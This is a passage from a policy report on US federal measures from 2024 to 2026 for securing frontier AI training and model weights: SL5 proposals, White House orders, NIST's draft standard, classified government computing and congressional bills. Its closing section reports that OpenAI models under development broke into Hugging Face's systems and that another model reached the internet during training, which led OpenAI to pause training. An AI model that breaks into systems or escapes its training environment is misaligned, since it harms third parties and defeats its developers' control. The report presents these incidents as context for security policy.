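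Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs and governments, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. The argument about incentives does not depend on trusting them, since the same problem arises in any industry whose accidents mostly hurt other people. Their financial interest matters more for claims about how much outside testing a lab needs. The experts consulted for the paper ranked partnerships between labs and the government sixth in importance and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first, which suggests that many of them shared Gladstone's doubt that defence alone would be enough.

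A rule would also need a standard that inspectors could apply. IAPS wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write one in stages, starting with current good practice and working up to defence against states. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines the threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations, which is closer to the first stage than to SL5.

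To keep the option of moving to SL5, a lab would have to pay for the buildings and press chipmakers for new features years ahead, even though it might never use that level of security. Under the Task Force's plan, the lab would also decide which models need SL5 and when to start the move, and a lab that was behind its competitors would have the most reason to wait. The move could then take six months. If a model turned out to be more capable than its makers had expected, a foreign intelligence service could use that time to steal it. A government mandate would let officials set the date instead, but they would have to know what the labs' unreleased models could do.

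## What the White House and Congress adopted, 2024 to 2026

No published federal rule in force in early December 2026 specifies where private labs must train frontier models or how strongly they must guard them. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both signed documents calling for secure AI computing, but the published texts place almost all the duties on government departments. Labs are mostly free to accept or refuse help.

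An October 2023 order by Biden applied more directly to the labs. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models to tell the government how they protected the training process and the model weights, but it did not require them to improve their security. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

### The October 2024 memorandum

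Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) less than a month before the USCC asked for an AGI Manhattan Project. In it, he accepted much of what Aschenbrenner had written about spying. The memorandum says that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their own national security, and that they have used research collaborations, investments, insiders and hacking to get at American science.

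Biden responded by assigning tasks to federal agencies, without requiring AI labs to change anything. The National Security Council's staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to recommend how intelligence agencies could better identify foreign threats to AI companies and chipmakers. Within 180 days, a wider group of agencies had to list the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways a foreign state could disrupt them. These agencies then had to keep reducing those risks. The government would assist companies where necessary.

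The memorandum offered some protection for algorithmic secrets. In it, Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or algorithmic improvements. The president can block a deal on the committee's advice, so the review carried real power over private companies. However, it applies only to foreign investment and does not protect against a spy who already works at a lab.

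The White House told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they built or renovated computer facilities. Where appropriate, they were to build sites that could use frontier AI for science and intelligence analysis. The Energy Department also had to start a pilot project to measure the performance and efficiency of "federated" AI, in which the data or computers are spread over several places. The pilot was to cover training at frontier scale, but the text did not say that the department should train a frontier model of its own.

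AI companies could voluntarily submit their models for testing in classified facilities. The NSA was to test how much models could help hackers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration was to test what information they could provide about nuclear weapons, which required a secure way to transfer a company's model into a government facility. A classified facility protects the copy that the government is testing, but the original stays wherever the company keeps it.

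Biden also made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States, and told departments to speed up visas for them. Full security clearances generally go only to American citizens, so a lab under classified-grade isolation would have struggled to employ many of the people he wanted to attract.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. By then most of its deadlines had passed.

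### Security as a condition of a lease

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, Biden signed the only order in this period that attached security conditions to frontier training. The White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their own land where a company could build a frontier AI data centre. Companies would compete for the leases. The winners would own their data centres, pay all construction costs and a market price for the land, and aim to have the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

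In their applications, companies had to describe the training they planned and propose security measures, including rules on who and what could enter. The departments would then write further conditions into the lease:

- The company would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These would cover everything developed or stored at the site, and the order named model weights explicitly.
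- It would report who was investing in the site and in the models, and limit the involvement of anyone the departments considered a security risk.
- It would work with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, on assessing its models for dangers to national security.
- It would offer those models to the government for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.

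The order resembled Nevo's plan for secure data centres, except that Nevo wanted the government to own them. Its security requirements were much weaker than classified-grade isolation, since it did not require an air gap or security clearances. It directed NIST to choose from "available" standards, but in January 2025 none of these came near SL5, and the SL5 Task Force did not yet exist. NIST was supposed to write better guidelines for frontier training later, so the conditions might have become stricter.

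The conditions also applied only to companies that wanted federal land. A lab that disliked them could build on private land, as most already did. Federal land gives the government leverage only if the land comes with something scarce, such as a quick connection to the power grid.

The departments were due to announce the winning companies by June 30, 2025. Three weeks after that deadline, Trump revoked the order.

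### Two documents from July 23, 2025

Trump replaced Biden's order with one meant to get data centres built faster. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) offers financial support and quicker environmental reviews to large projects, such as those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or have a sponsor investing at least $500 million. The Interior and Energy departments are to authorise data centres on suitable federal land, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases.

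Trump's order has no equivalent to Biden's conditions on model weights. It makes leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations", but force protection means protecting the base's own people and equipment. The departments can still negotiate stricter terms for a particular lease, but the order does not require them to.

The administration published the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) on the same day. Its section "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage" says the government will probably use AI with some of its most sensitive data, so the data centres where it deploys the models "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This standard is very close to RAND's definition of SL5, and no earlier White House document had set such a high security goal for AI data centres.

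Aschenbrenner and Gladstone wanted to stop China from stealing the model, whereas the plan's stated reason is to protect the intelligence reports and military data that officials will put into the model. A secure enough building would protect both the model and the data inside it, but not the copies of the weights that the company keeps elsewhere.

To this end, the plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST lead the writing of new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. It also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing.

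The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers to protect AI from hackers, insiders and other threats. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the plan with comments from its researchers (CNAS, 2025). One of them, Janet Egan, welcomed the security recommendation because companies lack the intelligence they need about sophisticated attackers, but added that mandatory requirements might be necessary in the longer term. Her colleague Michael Depp, writing about recruitment, mentioned in passing that the government "may not be training frontier models". That was the normal assumption in Washington eight months after the USCC had asked for a Manhattan Project.

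The plan is firmer on hardware, recommending that information and communications technology from foreign adversaries be kept out of American AI infrastructure, including the energy and telecommunications systems that support it. This covers private data centres as well as government ones. The government already had a way to enforce it. Geoff Gertz of CNAS pointed out that the Commerce Department has had the power to block such technology since 2019, and he thought a rule for data centres might be coming. Such a rule could ban the hidden modem that Gladstone feared in a Chinese transformer, but it would not fix delays in transformer delivery.

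The Action Plan is a list of recommendations with no legal force of its own. Agencies have to carry them out with the powers and money they already have.

### What became of the data centre standards

A year later, on July 27, 2026, NIST responded to the call for standards with a draft open for comment until September 25. The draft covers training because NIST describes the plan's high-security data centres as places for both training and running models. The plan's own section on these data centres did not mention training.

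The draft covers only what NIST calls the computing environment, meaning the processors, the storage, and the systems for access and management. It excludes the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST says a related project will cover. These excluded areas include almost everything that distinguishes a SCIF from an ordinary computer room.

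NIST had already written security guidance for scientific supercomputers, and the draft describes how AI data centres differ from them. RAND and Gladstone had already raised several of the threats it covers. One section is about the baseboard management controller, the small monitoring chip that worried the Harris brothers. NIST also warns that when a lab trains one model across several data centres, attackers can intercept the traffic between them, and that AI agents working inside a data centre can become insider threats. It notes that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves, and mentions air gaps as something operators sometimes need when they handle regulated data.

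*Data center security standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, helps explain why older standards fit badly. They mostly focus on traffic into and out of a data centre, but in a training cluster an enormous volume of data moves between the machines, so an intruder who is already inside may be hard to notice. The foundation suggests adapting existing NIST standards to AI, which is roughly what NIST is doing.

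Private companies don't have to follow the draft, which NIST offers to non-governmental organisations for voluntary use. The draft doesn't bind the military or the intelligence agencies either, because NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve. This is surprising, since the White House asked for the standards with those systems in mind. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies may be writing stricter standards of their own, which could well be classified. NIST calls the public draft groundwork for later guidelines.

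### The June 2026 order on advanced AI

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order about AI models that are good at hacking. Under the order, the government develops a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that joins can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

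By that stage the company has normally done most or all of the training. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access to the model. A lab can therefore expect the government to handle its model carefully without promising anything about its own training cluster.

The White House says that nothing in this part of Trump's order authorises mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use this framework to license frontier training and make SL5 security a condition of the licence. Congress could still create such a system, and the clause does not limit powers that come from other laws.

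The order is in force and states a general policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but most of its specific tasks concern attacks that use AI. These tasks include hardening federal computer systems and setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

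### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Three days later Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 and remains in force. It mainly aims to get the best commercial AI to soldiers and intelligence officers more quickly. It directs the heads of departments and agencies, and affects private companies only if they sell to those departments and agencies or choose to work with them.

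The part most relevant to isolation instructs White House officials to draw up a computing roadmap within 90 days, by September 3. The roadmap should include a test range for national security uses and "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" to support the next generation of AI systems operating at scale. All of this depends on funding from Congress.

The text does not specify whether agencies would train models at these facilities or only run them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum says the facilities are "to run future AI systems at scale", which suggests agencies would only run models there. This fits the rest of the policy, under which agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI. They may develop their own where security or mission needs make a commercial product unsuitable. That exception would let an agency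 train a large model in a classified facility, but it does not instruct agencies to build AGI there.

The memorandum also offers the labs more help than any earlier document did. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says that Trump directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The text is softer. Within 120 days, or by October 3, the Department of War, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include:

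- sharing intelligence about threats
- joint test attacks on AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

This covers much of what Nevo wanted from his sprint towards SL5, including the threat briefings that the Harris brothers thought should begin immediately. But Nevo also wanted tens of billions of dollars for buildings, and the White House set no security level for the partnerships to reach. If Aschenbrenner is right that labs neglect security because they are racing each other, the least secure labs may be the least willing to join. Much of the help would burden a lab very little, though. A company can receive threat briefings without slowing its research, whereas vetting and restrictions on access would be harder to accept.

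Trump's memorandum does include one penalty, which requires agencies to end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The policy that most obviously needs this penalty is that no company should be able to switch off or secretly change an AI system the military relies on. The memorandum came a few months after the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's AI. Its policies also require agencies to keep the AI they adopt confidential and secure, so an official could probably use the same penalty against a supplier that was careless with its model weights. The penalty would not affect a lab with no government contracts.

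The government may have done more than the public documents show, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex and does not require officials to publish the roadmap or the terms of the partnerships.

### A secret framework and a task force

The June order set an August 1 deadline for its voluntary framework. On August 5, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Lawmakers were attacking what they called an "ad-hoc" strategy, and technology companies were proposing ideas that would keep them receiving federal contracts.

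The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover training sites. They might, since a company worried about its contracts has a reason to accept conditions the law does not require. But the government has no clear way to enforce a voluntary arrangement, and secrecy makes enforcement harder because neither competitors nor Congress can see who has failed to comply.

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its heads are the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The force will approach groups including consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

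The force looks more like a forum for policy on AI's effects on society than the national AGI project its name might suggest, because one of its two heads is a consumer regulator and its consultation list includes religious groups. Clayton's role could still matter for isolation. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for SCIFs and was one of the officials responsible for the partnerships with labs, so the force has a leader who knows what classified-grade protection involves. The announcement did not change the rules for any lab.

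### What Congress passed

Congress has legislated on AI security mainly through the annual defence act, which sets policy for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity, solicits public comment* reports that the act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the security of the AI it buys. This provision gives the government leverage over private labs that the executive orders mostly lack. The Pentagon has often required its suppliers to follow NIST's cybersecurity standards, so otherwise voluntary guidance could become a condition of a defence contract.

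The effect of this requirement on training would depend on what the Pentagon asks suppliers to prove. If it asks only about the product it receives, a lab could deliver a well-protected copy of the model and train the next one on the same cluster. If it also asks how the supplier guards the original weights, the requirement would affect the lab's own data centres. In either case, a lab could avoid the requirement by giving up the contract.

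The intelligence provisions in the same act come closer to the isolation proposals. Congress told the NSA to write an "AI security playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft. The idea came from the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill of June 2025. Its sponsors wanted the NSA to identify which levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement, and to describe a hypothetical project for building advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. The second request turns Aschenbrenner's proposal into a planning exercise. The playbook could be valuable because the NSA knows things about Chinese espionage that RAND and Gladstone could not publish, but it is advice that labs can decline to follow.

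The act also created the Pentagon steering committee on AGI. Congress passes a defence act every year, so each year it could turn studies like these into requirements. The June 2026 amendment for war games about AGI would have added another study.

### The frontier AI bills of 2026

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

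Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That could help against misuse, but it would not prevent someone from stealing the weights earlier, while the model was in use only inside the company.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would probably learn a lot about the labs' security, which the government now hears about mainly from the labs. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This gives labs a reason to control their models carefully, but it doesn't clearly make them pay when someone steals the weights. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start,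 so they would not begin until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the act in January 2027.

None of the powers that Transformer describes would let a regulator directly decide where a company trains a model. A regulator that can block dangerous models might argue that a poorly guarded model is dangerous because China could steal it. The argument's success would depend on how the final text defined danger, and a company would probably challenge it in court.

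The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That would leave no frontier training to move into secure facilities. This bill isn't law either.

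### Secure computing for the government's own use

The published record largely supports the view that the federal government pursued secure computing for its own use and did not move commercial training into secure government facilities. The strictest security goal, set in the Action Plan, is for data centres that the military and intelligence agencies will use. The June 2026 memorandum calls for officials to write a roadmap that should include secure facilities for the same users, if Congress provides the money. The labs received offers of help and a voluntary draft standard.

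Biden's lease conditions are the main exception. They show that a government can attach security terms to private training without owning the lab, but Trump ended them after only six months, before their first construction deadline. The Pentagon's rules for suppliers are a partial exception and may become more important, since several labs want defence contracts.

The distinction may also matter less than it seems. If agencies learn to build and run data centres that can withstand a top-priority attack, the labs could later copy the designs or rent space in them. But a site designed for running finished models may be poorly suited to training, and the labs would benefit only if someone paid to convert it.

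The difference in treatment has a political explanation. When the government protects its own data, it bears the cost and gets the benefit. Requirements for the labs would slow the companies the administration is counting on to stay ahead of China. In the June order, Trump said the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Aschenbrenner expected officials to change their minds when AGI looked close. By December 2026 they were worried enough to ask for early access to new models, but not worried enough to tell companies where to train them.

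The table compares the main demands of the isolation proposals with what the government adopted.

| Demand | Who made it | What the government adopted | Does it bind private frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped training clusters | Aschenbrenner; SL5 Task Force | No requirement; NIST's draft mentions air gaps for some data | No |
| New, guarded sites for frontier training | Gladstone; Nevo | A roadmap for high-security facilities for national security agencies; leases on military land | No |
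| Clearances or strict vetting for lab staff | Aschenbrenner; Gladstone | An offer of help with vetting | No, voluntary |
| Threat intelligence and test attacks from the intelligence agencies | Aschenbrenner; Gladstone; Nevo | Partnerships with willing companies; the NSA's playbook | No, voluntary |
| Hardware free of Chinese components | Gladstone | A recommendation in the Action Plan, backed by an existing Commerce Department power | Only if the department applies that power to data centres |
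| A security standard for AI data centres | IAPS | A NIST draft that covers the computing environment only | No, voluntary |
| The same minimum security for every lab | Gekker and colleagues | No general rule; Biden's conditions for federal land, since revoked; a security framework for AI the Pentagon buys | Only through defence contracts, if the Pentagon's terms reach that far |
| A national AGI project with multiyear funding | USCC; Gladstone's plan if the country chose to have one | A Pentagon committee to study AGI | No |
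| Sabotage of Chinese AI projects | Gladstone | Nothing public | No |

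## Classified AI computing the government has funded or built

Federal agencies have bought or planned secure AI computing mostly to run models that companies trained elsewhere. An agency can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on the agency's own data, or train a new model from scratch. Only training from scratch would put the entire process of making a frontier model inside a classified facility, and no publicly known classified site does that at frontier scale.

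### The intelligence agencies' $9 billion

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for the intelligence agencies, according to current and former officials cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Congress still had to approve the money. The administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing sooner.

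Part of the $9 billion is for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs a great deal of electricity and liquid cooling. The newest versions of ChatGPT required these chips, and the classified networks had too few, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies struggled to test or use those versions. The officials wanted the chips for espionage work, such as finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked, and did not mention training a model.

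The agencies run their classified models mainly on a separate Amazon cloud that never connects to the public internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, companies cannot quickly upgrade ordinary data centres for classified work, so the agencies would face a long wait even after Congress paid. This supports Gladstone's claim that commercial buildings are hard to convert, although these upgrades would have to meet the existing standard for classified clouds, which may be lower than SL5. Isolation had already left the agencies behind ordinary customers, who could use the new models as soon as they came out.

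The NSA depends heavily on commercial models. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using the company's Mythos model.

### Training on classified data at the Pentagon

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies such as OpenAI or xAI could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be placed in an accredited data centre and trained on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to find out how well models performed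 with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

Until then, a model on a classified network could read a secret document to answer a question, but its weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning on such documents changes the weights, so the model could later repeat what it had learned, and the weights would need the same protection as the documents. A model trained on documents from several compartments could also reveal the contents of one compartment to a user cleared only for another.

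The Pentagon would therefore need classified-grade protection for these models even if China had no interest in stealing AI. But the company would keep the original on its own servers, as with models sent for classified testing.

The Pentagon already pays AI labs to build military tools. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence, and the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The contracts, worth at most $800 million in total, paid for applications of AI and not for a new frontier model.

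*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Defense Department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said the department had been wrong to rely on a single model when the leading model might change every month. An agency that thinks this way will want to rent models from several companies and has little reason to train its own.

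Vincent also found officials using military-tuned models on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. One official reported getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but the missing features are easy to check and would matter a great deal to an AI researcher.

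### Commercial clouds for classified work

In July 2026 CoreWeave, a company that rents computing to the biggest AI labs, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a cloud for the intelligence agencies and the Department of War. CoreWeave (2026) plans to put its equipment in SCIF-accredited data centres and offer it for training, fine-tuning and running models. Leidos would design the security, help with accreditation and connect the cloud to the agencies' systems.

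On technical grounds, this is the classified project best suited to frontier training, because CoreWeave intends to use the technology found in the most advanced commercial deployments. It is still only a plan, and the companies named no contract, location, chip count or power supply. They said the computing they install would depend on the agencies' missions and on federal funding priorities. They did not offer the cloud to private labs for their own training. A lab with cleared staff could in principle rent such a site, but the government would have to agree, and the site would have to be far larger than anything CoreWeave has announced for classified work.

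Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that "the constraint is not chips but clearance". The intelligence agencies' experience suggests that the two constraints are linked, since the agencies were short of the newest chips partly because they had too few approved buildings that could power and cool them. Constantin also points out that CoreWeave has a commercial motive, since a few giant customers provide most of its business.

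Amazon is also expanding its computing for the government. In November 2025 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret and Secret clouds and a third cloud for sensitive unclassified data. Amazon is paying for the construction and will earn the money back from the agencies that use it. In June 2026 it launched a cloud for companies' own Secret-level work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*.

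### The Energy Department's laboratories and land

The Energy Department has run a frontier model on a classified machine since 2025. For national security research, Los Alamos put OpenAI's o3 on Venado, a supercomputer with about 2,500 Nvidia chips from the generation before Blackwell. OpenAI had already trained o3 elsewhere.

The department also leads the Genesis Mission, which is less like a national AGI project than it sounds. Trump called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the November 2025 order that launched it. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and scientific data.

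The Genesis Mission has more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). By October the first year's portfolio had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects apply AI to science, and despite the announcement's title, the department did not announce a site for building superintelligence.

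Eleven companies have pledged another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Such credits usually pay for time in a company's own data centres. Microsoft's separate pledge of $60 million, for example, includes $40 million for its Azure cloud and AI services. Some of the mission therefore involves government researchers using commercial computers, the reverse of the isolation proposals, which would have company researchers use government computers.

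Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that Congress gave the department $150 million to create "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry. The laboratories would contribute decades of scientific data and new data from their simulations. This could produce valuable scientific models, but $150 million is less than the nearly $200 million that RAND cited for training Gemini Ultra in 2023.

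In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four sites on federal land where private companies could build AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A company could train a frontier model from scratch at any of them. But since Trump revoked Biden's lease conditions, no general rule has required tenants to protect their model weights.

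### Government and commercial sites compared

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, a large commercial site, is designed for about 1.2 gigawatts of power. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the cloud company Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Grace Blackwell chips for it. The agencies' $9 billion would cover less than a quarter of that order, even if they spent nothing on buildings, and several agencies would have to share the chips.

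| Site or programme | Intended use of AI | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' chips | Testing and running models | $9 billion, plus $800 million moved from other uses | Awaiting approval from Congress in May 2026 |
| Pentagon sites for training on secret data | Adapting models | Not announced | Under discussion in March 2026 |
| CoreWeave and Leidos cloud | Training, adapting and running models | Not announced | Planned |
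| Amazon's government clouds | Mostly running models | Up to $50 billion and nearly 1.3 gigawatts, over several regions | Announced in 2025 |
| Venado, Los Alamos | Running OpenAI models | About 2,500 AI chips | In use |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | Mainly weapons simulation, with some AI | About 44,500 AI-capable chips and 30 megawatts | In use |
| Solstice, Argonne | Training models for open science | 100,000 Blackwell chips | Announced in 2025; not classified |
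| Abilene, Texas | Commercial training and use | About 400,000 Grace Blackwell chips and 1.2 gigawatts | Commercial site |

El Capitan uses about one-fortieth of the power planned for Abilene, but it could still train a sizeable model. Each of its processors can do roughly 10^15 of the relevant operations per second. At a third of that speed, 44,500 of them would do nearly 4 × 10^25 operations in a month, about twice what the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required. So the government could probably have trained something like GPT-4 on a classified machine, if it had the methods and had paused the machine's nuclear weapons simulations for a few weeks. But companies have built much larger clusters since GPT-4.

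Amazon's expansion is the only classified project with a published power figure close to Abilene's. But its 1.3 gigawatts will be spread over several regions and three kinds of cloud, one of them unclassified. Training one model across distant sites is difficult, so the total is a poor measure of the largest model that any one of these clouds could train. Separate agencies could still easily run finished models on scattered computers.

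### OpenAI's "strategic compute" letter

Four days after the New York Times published its article on the chip shortage, OpenAI asked Congress to treat government computing as a permanent need. In a letter to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, the company's chief global affairs officer said the government should secure "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). He defined this as a dedicated, ready supply of the chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and technical staff needed to deploy the most advanced AI. He said the supply should be secure, replaceable as technology improves and available under government control. He did not specify an amount of money, chips or power.

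He mainly argues that frontier models improve within months but new computing capacity takes much longer to build, so an agency that waits for a better model before ordering chips will still be preparing for it when the next one arrives. He cites Venado as a success because Los Alamos already had the machine when o3 became available.

Lehane compares strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, but concedes that there are differences. An important one is that oil can sit in a salt cavern for decades, whereas Nvidia releases a better chip about once a year. A reserve of idle chips would soon be out of date, so the government would have to keep the chips in use and keep replacing them. Also, any suitable refinery can process the oil, but a computing reserve is useful for frontier AI only if a company supplies the model.

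OpenAI had a direct commercial interest in the answer. Its newest models needed the chips that the agencies lacked, whereas Anthropic's Mythos could also run on the previous generation. The shortage therefore put OpenAI, which did not yet have an NSA contract, at a disadvantage. Lehane did not mention this in the letter. His point about construction times is still sound, and the officials who described the shortage made a similar point. But Congress would need an adviser with less at stake to tell it how much computing to buy.

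In the 2026 letter, OpenAI asked Washington for secure places where the government could run its models, but not for a secure place to train them. Chips bought for running models can often train them too, so a large enough reserve in one location could give a later government the option of training models there. Lehane's proposal would not require the government to put that many chips in one place.

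### Commercial AI beside nuclear weapons work

Moving AI companies closer to the national laboratories creates its own security problems. Wentz notes in his CSIS article that classified nuclear weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, but much of the research around them does not. AI training systems, places for preparing data and shared cloud tools are often in less restricted areas. A hacker trying to steal a company's AI could also obtain information related to nuclear weapons.

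The victim could also misread the attack. If Chinese hackers wanted only model weights but entered a network connected with nuclear weapons research, American officials might think they were preparing to attack the arsenal and retaliate much harder than they would for ordinary commercial spying. Wentz accepts that the prospect of such retaliation could deter some attackers, but he thinks it makes any attack that still happens more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about a similar mistake when they asked governments to agree in advance on how they would respond to sabotage.

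Partnerships also give attackers more ways in. A spy who cannot get into Los Alamos can try a university or cloud company that holds some of the same data. The government's proposed American Science Cloud would add many more partners by sharing laboratory data among agencies, companies and universities. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data from other targets.

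This evidence shows that attackers can get in through weaker partners. Wentz does not describe any case of hackers using an AI partnership to reach nuclear secrets, or of a government mistaking AI espionage for an attack on its arsenal. His argument is also about partnerships with connected systems. A fully isolated training cluster would avoid many of these risks, though it would still bring more people and equipment into places that foreign spies have watched since the 1940s. Two of the four sites the department chose for private data centres, Oak Ridge and Savannah River, do nuclear weapons work, so the companies that build there may face the problem soon.

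CSIS published three recommendations with the critique:

- Congress should renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats.
- The government should designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that they get more intelligence about attackers and faster help after a breach.
- The American Science Cloud should check the identity of its users and approve them before giving them laboratory data, and the most sensitive data should stay inside the laboratories.

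Keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories would most reduce the risk Wentz describes, because a hacker who broke into a partner's systems would not find that data there. Better information sharing helps defenders respond to an attack but leaves the laboratories' connections to their partners in place. Wentz thinks AI could help the laboratories find faults in the nuclear stockpile and detect intruders, so he does not ask them to end their partnerships.

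## OpenAI's move to training without live internet access

No publicly known government site trains frontier models, but in 2026 OpenAI took its own frontier training off the live internet. No published law or order required this. Aschenbrenner had argued that labs will not accept security measures that slow their research while their competitors go without, and Gekker and colleagues largely agreed that labs would have to be forced to accept such measures. OpenAI's decision is the best test of that claim so far.

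### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acted after models it was developing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and another model reached the internet during training in September. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models.

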